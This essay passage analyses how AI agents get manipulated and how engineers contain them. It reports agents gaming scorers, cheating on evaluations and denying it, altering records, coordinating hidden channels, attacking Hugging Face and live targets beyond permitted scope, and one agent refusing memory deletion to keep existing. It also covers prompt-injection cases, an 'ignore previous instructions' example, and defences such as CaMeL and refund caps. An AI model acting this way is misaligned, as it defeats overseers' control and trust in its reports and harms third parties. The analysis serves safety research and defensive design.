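A manipulator can also try to change the target's idea of who it is. The thief might tell the guard, "You're acting head of security tonight, so it's your decision." The guard can check this against his contract and his memory of the job. An AI receptionist gets much of its role from written instructions, and the thief's message also reaches it as text.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* kept their names, characters and operating instructions in files that they could edit. When one of them accepted an impostor as its owner, it deleted the files that held its memory and character, changed its name and gave the impostor administrative control. It had caught the same impostor in an earlier conversation, but could not access that conversation when the impostor started a new one. Cruder claims of special authority, tried in more than 14 variations, all failed against an agent.

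Ward divides self-awareness into four abilities. A system may know facts about itself, know that those facts apply to *it*, learn about itself by introspection, and reflect on its own goals. A false role interferes with the second ability, since the receptionist may know exactly what a head of security is allowed to do and be wrong only about whether it is one. Ward also argues that a system that evaluates its own goals may come to change them, so a manipulator could try to persuade the receptionist to stop guarding the archive. This supports the argument that self-awareness makes a system manipulable, although Ward knew of no tests of whether AI systems can reflect on their goals.

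But a self-image can also protect against manipulation. A guard who thinks of himself as someone who doesn't take bribes is harder to bribe. The agent that gave in to guilt finally refused to delete its entire memory file, saying it would cease to exist as "a coherent agent". It kept refusing even when another agent argued that losing one's memory is not the same as dying.

Shapira and colleagues blame many of the failures on too *little* self-awareness. They argue that the agents lacked the self-model they needed to recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owners. They say the agents also lacked a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom they serve and whom their actions affect. If they are right, agents with better models of themselves and their stakeholders would be harder to manipulate. The study cannot confirm this, because the researchers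 did not compare agents with better and worse self-models.

### Drills and false alarms

The thief might also say that the break-in is only a security drill. This lie works only on a target that distinguishes tests from real events and acts differently in each, which a lock doesn't do. Language models sometimes notice that someone is testing them, and if an AI receptionist treats tests as harmless, the thief has a reason to fake one.

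One agent in the study received instructions for a supposed day of security tests and followed them by trying to get other agents to shut down. It refused such instructions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal, and the agent eventually complied in every case.

Persistence can defeat even a target that is usually careful. If a receptionist falls for 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. A guard would become suspicious long before the three-hundredth attempt, but a receptionist that remembers no previous conversations would have no reason to.

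An agent can also make the opposite error and dismiss a real emergency as a test or a trick. Two agents received a message, supposedly from their owner, saying that somebody had taken over his accounts. They correctly rejected it as manipulation. But they checked the claim by asking the allegedly stolen account, and a thief controlling it would have given them the same reassurance. They also rejected every other form of proof the sender offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts could not have convinced them.

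The company can make the lie about drills ineffective without making anyone less aware of drills. If the guard checks every visitor's pass during drills too, being told that tonight is a drill gives him no reason to skip the check. This defence works wherever a test and a real event call for the same action.

### More routes, more defences

The premise that more beliefs and goals give a manipulator more routes leaves out how well each route works. Suppose a stolen key always opens a lock, but showing it to a guard works only 20% of the time, and lies, flattery and threats each work on the guard 10% of the time. The guard offers four routes and the lock only one, but a thief who tries a single route on the guard succeeds at most 20% of the time, compared with 100% for the lock. Trying all four on the guard, with independent chances, would raise that only to about 42% (1 − 0.8 × 0.9³).

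The premise is partly true, because adding a route can never lower a thief's chances if nothing else changes. But something else usually does change, because the understanding that opens a new route can also close an old one. The thief can lie to the guard about the finance director only because the guard knows who she is, but that knowledge also lets the guard notice the stolen key. Whether a system with more understanding is easier to manipulate therefore depends on how much easier or harder each route becomes, which only measurement can determine.

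In one example from the study, understanding served as a defence. A researcher asked two agents separately to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When the agents later posted summaries of their work, the one that had refused warned the other that the requests followed a suspicious pattern, and the other wrote that it would stop complying. Shapira and colleagues could not find this policy in the second agent's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

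### Openness to reasons

Self-awareness may also matter less to whether a system can be manipulated than the argument's conclusion implies. Two simpler receptionists illustrate this. One is a filter that estimates the probability that a message came from the manager and opens the door if it is above 95%. It has no picture of itself, and nobody can flatter or threaten it, but a good forgery will still get it to open the door. The other has a detailed picture of itself. It can identify which model it is, detect when someone is testing it and predict its own mistakes. But it opens the archive at nine each morning and closes it at five whatever anyone tells it, so the thief can't talk it into opening the door at night.

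The comparison suggests that the basic weakness is being open to information the system cannot check. Self-awareness is neither necessary nor sufficient for that weakness. If a system is already open in this way, self-awareness adds particular routes for manipulation, such as false roles and fake drills.

Shapira and colleagues' main structural explanation for prompt injection does not mention self-awareness either. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as tokens in the same stream of text, so they conclude that it cannot reliably tell which instructions are genuine. They do think better engineering can fix some of the failures. For example, giving the agent its owner's permanent account number would have partly protected it against the impostor.

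An agent can also be open to persuasion on some matters and not on others. The receptionist has to accept news about appointments, but it doesn't need to let anyone at the front desk change its decision about who may enter the archive. One agent in the study disclosed private emails to a researcher but then refused to alter the stored records directly, although he argued that its set-up allowed this. The argument therefore shows that people can manipulate a useful agent on matters where it accepts their input, and these may not include the most important ones.

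If an agent does not respond to reasons, people cannot use reasons to correct its mistakes. The agent that had agreed out of apparent guilt to leave the chat server spent over an hour repeating that it would go. Its owner then told it that it could stay and should remove anyone who tried to drive it out, and it changed course immediately. An agent that nobody could persuade would have persisted in its mistake. But the impostor later exploited the agent's readiness to obey its owner.

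## The objection that current systems lack agency and self-awareness

An AI receptionist that guards an archive writes as if it had an employer, a job and a visitor to deal with. Sceptics deny that there is any agency or self-awareness behind the writing. They argue that a language model produces likely text, and since its training text includes the words of many receptionists, it writes roughly what a receptionist would have written. If a thief's message gets it to open the door, the thief has found an input for which training produced a bad output, much as a smuggler might find an angle at which a scanner misses a pistol, rather than changed anyone's mind. On this view, better training or a better-designed door would fix the failure, and nobody can learn from it how easy it is to manipulate a mind.

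### Imitated agency

*It's not Intelligence*, a 2016 blog post from Conscious Entities, stated the objection before chatbots were common. It separated computing speed, inventiveness and agency, which people lump together as intelligence. Computers were plainly getting faster, but the post said that progress on agency was "still at zero" and that existing systems offered "nothing better than an imitation of agency". It also denied that agency comes in degrees.

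Language models have become far more fluent since then, but many researchers remain unconvinced. Ward names Bender and Shanahan among those who doubt that language models could have mental states even in principle. Bender and her co-authors called such models "stochastic parrots" in the title of a 2021 paper. In a passage that Ward quotes, Shanahan argues that people learn language by dealing with other speakers in a shared world, whereas a large language model is "a disembodied computational entity".

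In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) accept that some AI systems are agents. But they say that chatbots "lack a unified self, consciousness, or affect" and can only simulate traits such as supportiveness in a shallow way. They mention a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because it had become sycophantic, apparently after a change meant to make it more agreeable. If a human receptionist began flattering every visitor overnight, colleagues would look for her motive. ChatGPT's behaviour changed because the developer adjusted it, as the sceptics would expect.

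A reader of the 2016 post replied that "the imitation of agency is all AIs need to be a threat". The reader was thinking of the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is never enough for real understanding. Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't limit how good the imitation can be, and a perfect imitation would do whatever a real agent would. If an actor playing a guard admits anyone with a forged pass, he lets in as many thieves as a real guard would by doing the same.

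So the objection matters for reliability only if the imitation is poor. The blog's author thought it was, remarking in the same discussion that a self-driving car "is never really going to come up with new plans". If a system makes no plans and drops its goal at the first obstacle, a manipulator has few goals to exploit. But that claim is about how particular systems behave, and it can become false as systems change.

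### Gullible for lack of a self

In their January 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan reverse the manipulability argument. They think language models are easy to trick because the models have too little of what makes up a human self.

Their example is a drive-through restaurant. A customer orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but language models do comparable things when a message tells them to ignore their instructions. Schneier and Raghavan credit the worker with three layers of defence:

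- Instinct gives people a rough sense of what is normal and what is risky, and makes them especially careful about anything they cannot undo.
- Social learning teaches them whom to trust. They remember who has helped and who has cheated, and feelings such as gratitude and anger lead them to respond accordingly.
- Institutions train them for the particular job, with procedures, approvals and a manager to call when something is unusual.

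Together these layers let the worker judge a request by what is happening at the window, who is asking and what the job allows. The worker can also weigh these against one another, for example by following the rules even though the customer is angry. People also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex. If something feels wrong, they stop acting automatically and think again.

A language model receives its context as text. If someone asks a chatbot whether a restaurant worker should give a customer all the money, it will answer no. But according to Schneier and Raghavan, it cannot distinguish serving the customer itself from discussing an imaginary case. Developers have also trained it to please whoever is talking to it and to give an answer where a worker might say, "Let me ask my boss." The essay mentions a story about a Taco Bell AI ordering system that crashed when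 a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request that would have made a human worker laugh.

This diagnosis resembles the one that Shapira and colleagues gave for their six agents. But Schneier and Raghavan support their claim that models are "far more gullible than people" with anecdotes, not measured rates, and one of the anecdotes counts against their claim. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants, said he was a police officer and talked managers into strip-searching employees. The managers had instincts, social experience and workplace training. These three layers stop a crude demand for cash, but a patient liar can exploit the habits they produce, as this caller exploited the managers' readiness to obey the police.

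Schneier and Raghavan agree with the sceptics about only part of the cause. They blame overconfidence and eagerness to please on choices in training, and the missing reflex on engineering. They call prompt injection "unsolvable" in one place but say elsewhere, more carefully, that nobody knows whether a language model can be made immune to it. They also think the problem gets worse when developers give a model tools and let it act independently, because a tricked chatbot produces bad text, while a tricked agent can hand over money. For agents, they expect developers will have to give up speed, intelligence or security.

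### Tests for agency

The sceptics' premise is that current systems have no real agency. Ward examined the evidence while considering when an AI system would count as a person. He proposed three necessary conditions: agency, self-awareness and theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others). He found the evidence on whether any current system meets these conditions "surprisingly inconclusive".

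To assess agency, Ward looks for behaviour that adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to reach coherent goals. A chess program does this in one narrow environment. A language model copes with many more, but irrelevant details in the wording of a request may change its behaviour, which suggests that it lacks settled goals. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, arguably makes a language model's behaviour more coherent. The results for theory of mind are also mixed. Some models beat people on psychologists' tests of irony and false belief, but their scores vary greatly with the prompt and details of training.

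Ward's evidence came mostly from models of 2024 and earlier, such as GPT-4, so his verdict does not settle what later agents can do. Chai and Railton provide a more detailed checklist. They treat agency as a cluster of seven capacities that each come in degrees:

1. representing the environment, one's own state and the available actions;
2. having goals and directing resources towards them;
3. estimating how valuable each action would be;
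4. choosing an action on that basis;
5. planning and monitoring a series of actions;
6. learning from differences between what one expected and what happened;
7. doing all this more or less without outside control.

A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle, has some of these capacities but cannot plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has some. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either one an agent, as long as people keep its limits in mind. Current AI agents have more agency, though people still supply most of their final goals and the systems choose only the intermediate steps.

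A goal supplied by someone else can still be exploited, though sceptics could reply that it is not really the system's own. A thief, for example, can exploit a guard's wish to carry out an employer's instructions. Agency also does not require a unified self. Chai and Railton compare AI agents with companies, which pursue goals, cooperate, break rules and respond to fines without a single mind. A company can also make a bad decision because someone gave it false sales figures.

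Crook offers a reason to distrust first impressions of whether a system is an agent. People tend to recognise agents by their bodies, by movement that seems to have no outside cause, and by their persistence over time. The properties that make an agent hard to deal with are partly different, and include flexibility, fast learning and effective pursuit of goals. A system can have many of these properties but few of the ones people use to recognise agents, so people may treat it as a mere tool while it works against them.

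### What models know about themselves

It is easier to test whether a model has information about itself than whether it has goals. Laine and colleagues, whose experiments Ward summarises, asked models which model they were and when their training data ended. The best models scored above chance but well below the human baseline.

A model could answer questions about itself from its training text, just as people can learn about their own livers from an anatomy book. Researchers therefore test introspection with questions whose answers are unlikely to be in that text. Laine and colleagues asked models how many tokens represented a particular part of their input. Binder and colleagues found that models can predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, apparently by drawing on internal information. Betley and colleagues trained models further on examples of high-risk decisions that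 never explicitly mentioned risk-taking, and the models could then describe their tendency to take risks. Some could also tell whether they had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, even though the trigger was absent.

These results count against the claim that language models have no information about themselves, but they don't show that the information is complete or that a model will report it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has begun testing whether models cheat in its evaluations, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. An observer who has only the answer cannot tell whether a false denial comes from ignorance or concealment.

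A model can also have information about its situation, such as whether someone is testing it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from users, and these actions became much rarer. But the models' chains of thought, the text they write to work through a problem before answering, often showed that they thought they were being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, and could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

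OpenAI (2026) has since begun to measure "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone grades, rewards or monitors it. It uses the narrower term "oversight gaming" when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. The two terms roughly match the distinction between having information about one's situation and using it. However, OpenAI counts only reasoning that appears in the chain of thought. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there, so the measure could miss some cases.

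Models sometimes detect that they are in a test, so Schneier and Raghavan's claim that a model does not know whether it is really serving customers is too sweeping.

### Actions that nobody requested

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, worked with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

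OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased internal model.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the software. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag and reject any that did not come from breaking in, so they looked for ways to fool it.

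Chai and Railton's seven capacities can be compared with what METR found:

| Capacity | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Representation | Noticed traces of other agents that they were not supposed to meet |
| Goal-directedness | Kept working towards a passing score on tasks that they could not properly solve |
| Expectation | Held back flags that they thought the scorer would reject |
| Decision-making | Pursued some ways of fooling the scorer rather than others |
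| Planning | Divided the work and assigned parts of it to one another over several days |
| Learning | Ran experiments, some of which put their own scores at risk, and shared the results |
| Autonomy | Set up the message board and joined the attack without any request from a person |

This behavior shows a good deal of agency in the functional sense. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not switched on the check that the agents feared, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. Someone who knew only the facts about the scorer would have predicted that they would. They instead kept working for days, and an observer can't explain why without mentioning their false belief about the scorer. The agents therefore pass Ward's test of whether talk of beliefs and goals is useful.

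They also had some functional self-awareness. They took into account that a scorer might read the records of their own actions, and they looked for ways to alter those records.

The investigation had serious limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the published account. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong pointed out that the team could not run the internal model mainly responsible. As a result, what the agents did is fairly clear, but why they did it is much less clear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine which "motives" drove such behaviour and how training and deployment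 produced them.

Sceptics can answer that the test was defective, as some of the LessWrong readers argued in detail. They cited an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and argued that impossible tasks are well known to provoke rule-breaking. A model told to hack will tend to hack something else if it cannot succeed honestly.

A smaller incident at AISI supports the same reading. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It had given the agents internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, AISI did not explicitly tell the agents how they could and could not use that access, and has named this omission as a possible contributing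 cause.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", apparently after the folk-tale genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The term fits cases in which nobody had tricked the agents, and it describes a different failure from the gullibility that Schneier and Raghavan described in January. These incidents are evidence about unpredictability and the pursuit of goals, and only indirectly about manipulation.

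METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. If agents accept work that strangers propose in messages, an attacker who could post such messages might be able to recruit them too.

The agents' reasoning shows that many joined the attack after recognising that it lay outside their task, which would make a person stop and think. At least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Schneier and Raghavan would expect a model to carry on because it fails to see that anything is wrong, so these cases also complicate the idea of a missing interruption reflex.

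If bad tasks and training caused the behaviour, better training should reduce it. The results for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, are mixed. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, designed after the Hugging Face incident, that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond the permitted targets. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds for public use, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond those targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra also took fewer unauthorised and destructive actions than Sol in realistic office and browsing tasks.

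In September 2026, however, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI's result suggests that developers can train away a particular kind of overreach, but AISI's suggests that success in one setting is a poor guide to another, as one would expect if Ward's doubts about coherent goals are right.

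### False, premature or functional

If the sceptics are right that no current system has a mind, they might conclude that the manipulability argument is false, that it is true but does not yet apply to anything, or that it applies to anything that behaves like an agent, whether or not it has a mind.

The evidence does not show that the argument is false. Language models may be easy to fool because they have little sense of who they are, and people can fool image classifiers, which have none. But a sense of self can also give people ways to manipulate an agent, as it did with the restaurant managers who obeyed someone posing as a police officer. Schneier and Raghavan's diagnosis counts against the claim that manipulation gets easier as self-awareness grows, but not against the weaker claim that people can mislead any agent that acts on reasons it cannot check.

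In 2016 it was reasonable to conclude that the argument was premature, and for some systems it still is. A luggage scanner in 2026, for example, has no plans for a manipulator to redirect. The conclusion is wrong for agents that can organise hundreds of others around a mistaken belief about a scorer. The same airport could use both kinds of system, so the objection has to be judged separately for each one.

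The last conclusion has the best support. The manipulability argument requires only that a system's behaviour depend on something that works like beliefs and goals, whether or not the system experiences anything. The ExploitGym agents acted on a false belief they had formed themselves. If someone had convinced them that the scorer made no such check, many would probably have submitted their flags and stopped, though METR did not test this. A lie could presumably have redirected them in the same way.

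Sceptics are still right that in many cases developers can fix the problem without a theory of the agent's mind, even if the agent has motives in the functional sense. They can repair an impossible task, state the limits on internet access or change what training rewards.

Their account of models as imitators gives less reason to expect predictability than it may seem to. Observers could predict that Deep Blue would try to win because its goal stayed the same throughout the game. A model that imitates whichever character the text suggests has no such fixed goal. A company expects its AI receptionist to keep strangers out of the archive because receptionists do that, but a visitor's message may be enough to make it play a different character.

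## The view that reliability can be built around a learned model

A bank can't be certain that its clerks will spot every forged letter, so it limits what any one clerk can pay out. Suppose a clerk can pay up to £500 a day, and the payment software rejects anything above that without a manager's approval. A fraudster who completely fools the clerk still gets at most £500 a day. The bank can rely on this figure without knowing how gullible the clerk is or what lie the fraudster will tell.

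Many engineers want to treat learned models the same way. They ask what the worst visitor could get an AI receptionist to do, and then restrict that. They don't need to settle whether the receptionist has beliefs or only imitates someone who does. They claim that a dependable system can contain an undependable part, as long as something dependable controls what that part can affect.

This approach differs from making the model harder to fool. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, objects to defences that use one AI to detect attacks on another, because a detector that catches 99% of attacks leaves attackers free to search for the other 1%. Two fallible checks may also fail together. Two clerks who each accept 1% of forged letters would both accept only one forgery in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but a forgery good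 enough to fool one clerk may well fool the other. Two copies of the same language model are even more likely to share a mistake. The payment software avoids this problem because it checks the amount without reading the letter.

### OpenAI's refund desk

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this thinking to ChatGPT. It reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, an email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among ordinary requests, it claimed that the recipient's AI assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in a test where the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. According to OpenAI, filters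 that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss such attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer wants the worker to compensate customers whose parcels arrive late or broken, but some customers will lie, and a few may make threats. The employer gives its staff rules but still expects customers to mislead them sometimes, so its software limits how much they can refund. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human would need in the same job and to build those, even though it expects the most intelligent models to resist such tricks better than people do.

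Suppose the software limits refunds to £50 per order and £2,000 per day. These limits don't make any of the model's decisions correct, but attackers who fool it every time can take at most £2,000 a day. Once they have taken that much, honest customers get no refunds until the next day.

Caps work less well for secrets, because one message can give away a password. In OpenAI's analysis of these cases, an attacker needs both a *source*, which is a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A web page that the agent reads can be a source. Following a link can be a sink, because the link's address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Designers can therefore concentrate on the points where outside material could influence a dangerous action.

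OpenAI says that most attempts to steal information from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model's training leads it to refuse. For the remaining cases, OpenAI built Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the model is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. Safe Url then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. This protection is less certain than a refund cap because the software must first recognise the leak, and OpenAI's account gives no figure for how often it misses one.

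### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further by building the separation into the system's structure. It develops a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans and another reads. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), a post on Schneier's blog, describes CaMeL as an apparently important advance.

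Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A planner, which is a language model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, asks a second model for Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the planner.
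3. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an address. It cannot use any tools, and the interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may see it. A value inherits the tags of whatever it came from, so the address counts as untrusted because the email does.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. In this example the policy allows emails only to trusted addresses. If the user has already approved Bob's address, the reminder goes out. If not, the software can ask the user.

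Suppose the last email came from an attacker and tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox. The planner never reads the email, so the email cannot add a forwarding step to the planner's program. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. Willison's original design had no tags and would have sent the reminder to the attacker, but CaMeL's policy check catches the substitution.

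*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first of these protections control-flow integrity, which means that the system can take only actions that appear in a plan written from trusted information. The protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is, because the interpreter can't be persuaded. It also makes the assistant predictable in a useful way. An observer may not know which address the quarantined model will return, but can rule out the assistant forwarding the inbox.

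### What CaMeL does not guarantee

CaMeL controls what the system does with information but does not check whether it is true. If someone has planted a false sales figure in a report, a summary of the report may repeat it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that a summary could pass on a hidden instruction for the user to follow. They also note that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, even though a fraudster may have persuaded the user to type it. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and propose remedies of their own, but both gaps they describe follow from CaMeL's design.

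False information can also determine which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write branches in advance for everything the agent might find there. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. One common branch closes a website's cookie notice. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it, which took it to a site of the attacker's choice. Control-flow integrity did not prevent this because the plan allowed a click on a cookie notice.

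The tags can also fail to follow information everywhere it goes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL marks a value as secret if a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not if such a step leaves it unchanged. An unchanged value can still reveal the secret. Suppose an accountant has agreed to lower a window blind whenever the company's bank balance falls below £10,000. A passer-by who sees the blind still up learns that the balance has not fallen below £10,000, although nobody has touched the blind. An attacker cannot write CaMeL's plan, so this leak requires a planner that happens to produce such a program, but the tracking is still not a complete guarantee. The paper offers a competing system that closes this kind of leak, with computer-checked proofs.

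A more practical gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three agents with CaMeL, but switched off the policy checks. One agent searched a database of job applicants, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent's planner never received the instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, planned accordingly and emailed the data to the outsider.

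Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL. Protecting each agent individually reduced this to 0.2%, and the new scheme reduced it to zero in 949 attempts per model. The attacks came from a fixed list, so this result is weaker evidence than the structural argument behind the scheme.

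### How many tasks CaMeL loses

A planner that can't look at the data will sometimes write a plan that doesn't work. Policies can also block workable plans. For example, if a user asks an assistant to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, a strict policy forbids the payment because the details come from an untrusted page.

Tallam and Miller cite an earlier figure of 67% for CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo. Completion rates were lower in later tests with CaMeL's policies switched on. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, ran AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks without any attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapted version of CaMeL as a comparison for its own defence, which completed 59 of the same 97 tasks. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each.

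| Test | Set-up | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, policies on | 49 of 97 (51%) |
| *SecureClaw* | Adapted version of CaMeL | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) |

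The tests used different models and settings, so the differences between research groups' results mean little. Some of the failures also have nothing to do with security. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed under both CaMeL and their extension of it because the plan did not do what the user had asked. The comparison within the banking tests is more informative because only the policies changed. GPT-5.2 lost 14 of its 32 successes when the policies were switched on.

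Better planners reduce the first kind of loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared protected and unprotected agents on 112 industrial tasks, with the policies off. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. For agents that operate a computer, Foerster and colleagues say their version keeps up to 57% of frontier models' performance. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On the same 109 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62 with five attempts and 31 with one.

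It is less clear that better planners can reduce the losses from policies. GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 each completed 18 of 48 banking runs with policies on, although 16 tasks are too few to show that the model makes no difference. A better planner may find a permitted way to achieve the same goal, but there may be none if the task itself requires a payment to an untrusted address.

The software can ask the user to approve the payment instead. But Willison notes that people who see too many of these requests start to approve everything. The CaMeL paper also mentions this problem, and says that prompt injection attacks are "not fully solved".

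Some rules concern the whole plan rather than one action. For example, a company may require that its AI agent get approval before it disconnects a computer and later close the incident ticket. CaMeL's policies apply to one action at a time, so Nikolaou and colleagues added a program that checks the complete plan before it runs. They wrote seven unsafe plans to test such rules. The new check rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL's policies do not cover, so the result shows that engineers can extend the method but does not measure how often real plans are unsafe.

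### Forecasting when a model will fail

CaMeL does not prevent errors that occur without an attack, such as a model misreading a blurred invoice. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed the validity envelope, addresses these with a second model, called an assessor. The assessor learns from past results to predict whether the first model will succeed on a given case. If the assessor predicts that failure is likely, the system refuses the case or passes it to a person.

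Suppose a bank uses a model to read the amounts on 100 handwritten cheques. The model reads 85 correctly and 15 wrongly. An assessor ranks the cheques by how likely the model is to read them correctly, and the bank sends the 20 least certain to a clerk. If the assessor is good, those 20 might include 12 of the 15 errors:

| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cheques | 85 | 15 | 15% |
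| The 20 refused | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| The 80 accepted | 77 | 3 | 3.75% |

Refusing a fifth of the cases has removed four-fifths of the errors. An assessor that picked 20 cheques at random would have removed only three errors on average and left the error rate at 15%.

The bank has lost eight correct readings and has to pay a clerk to read 20 cheques. Suppose a wrong reading costs £50 to correct, and the clerk costs £10 per cheque and makes no mistakes. Without refusals, the errors cost 15 × £50 = £750. With refusals, the bank pays 3 × £50 for the remaining errors and 20 × £10 for the clerk, or £350 in total. Refusing another 20 cheques would cost £200 more and save at most £150, so the bank should stop at 20 and accept that it will probably misread about three cheques in every hundred.

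Real results have been more modest. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which an assessor forecast whether versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would reformat data correctly. The system refused any case that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.2% of all cases to 69.2% of accepted cases, so nearly a third of the accepted cases still failed. A stricter threshold would have removed more errors, but also more correct answers.

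The assessor can also be the model itself or a person. In the GPT-3 study, the models' own confidence predicted their success slightly better than the external assessor did, but obtaining it required running the model first. OpenAI found that later training on human preferences made a model's stated confidence less accurate. People's judgment of a question's difficulty predicts fairly well whether a language model will answer it correctly, but they make poor use of this judgment when checking its answers for errors.

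If assessors are good enough, a company might prefer a weaker model whose failures are easier to predict. In a competition that tested AI agents on tasks designed for animals, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru, but its failures were much harder to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests that Juohmaru could be the better choice, depending on how much a user values knowing when the system will fail.

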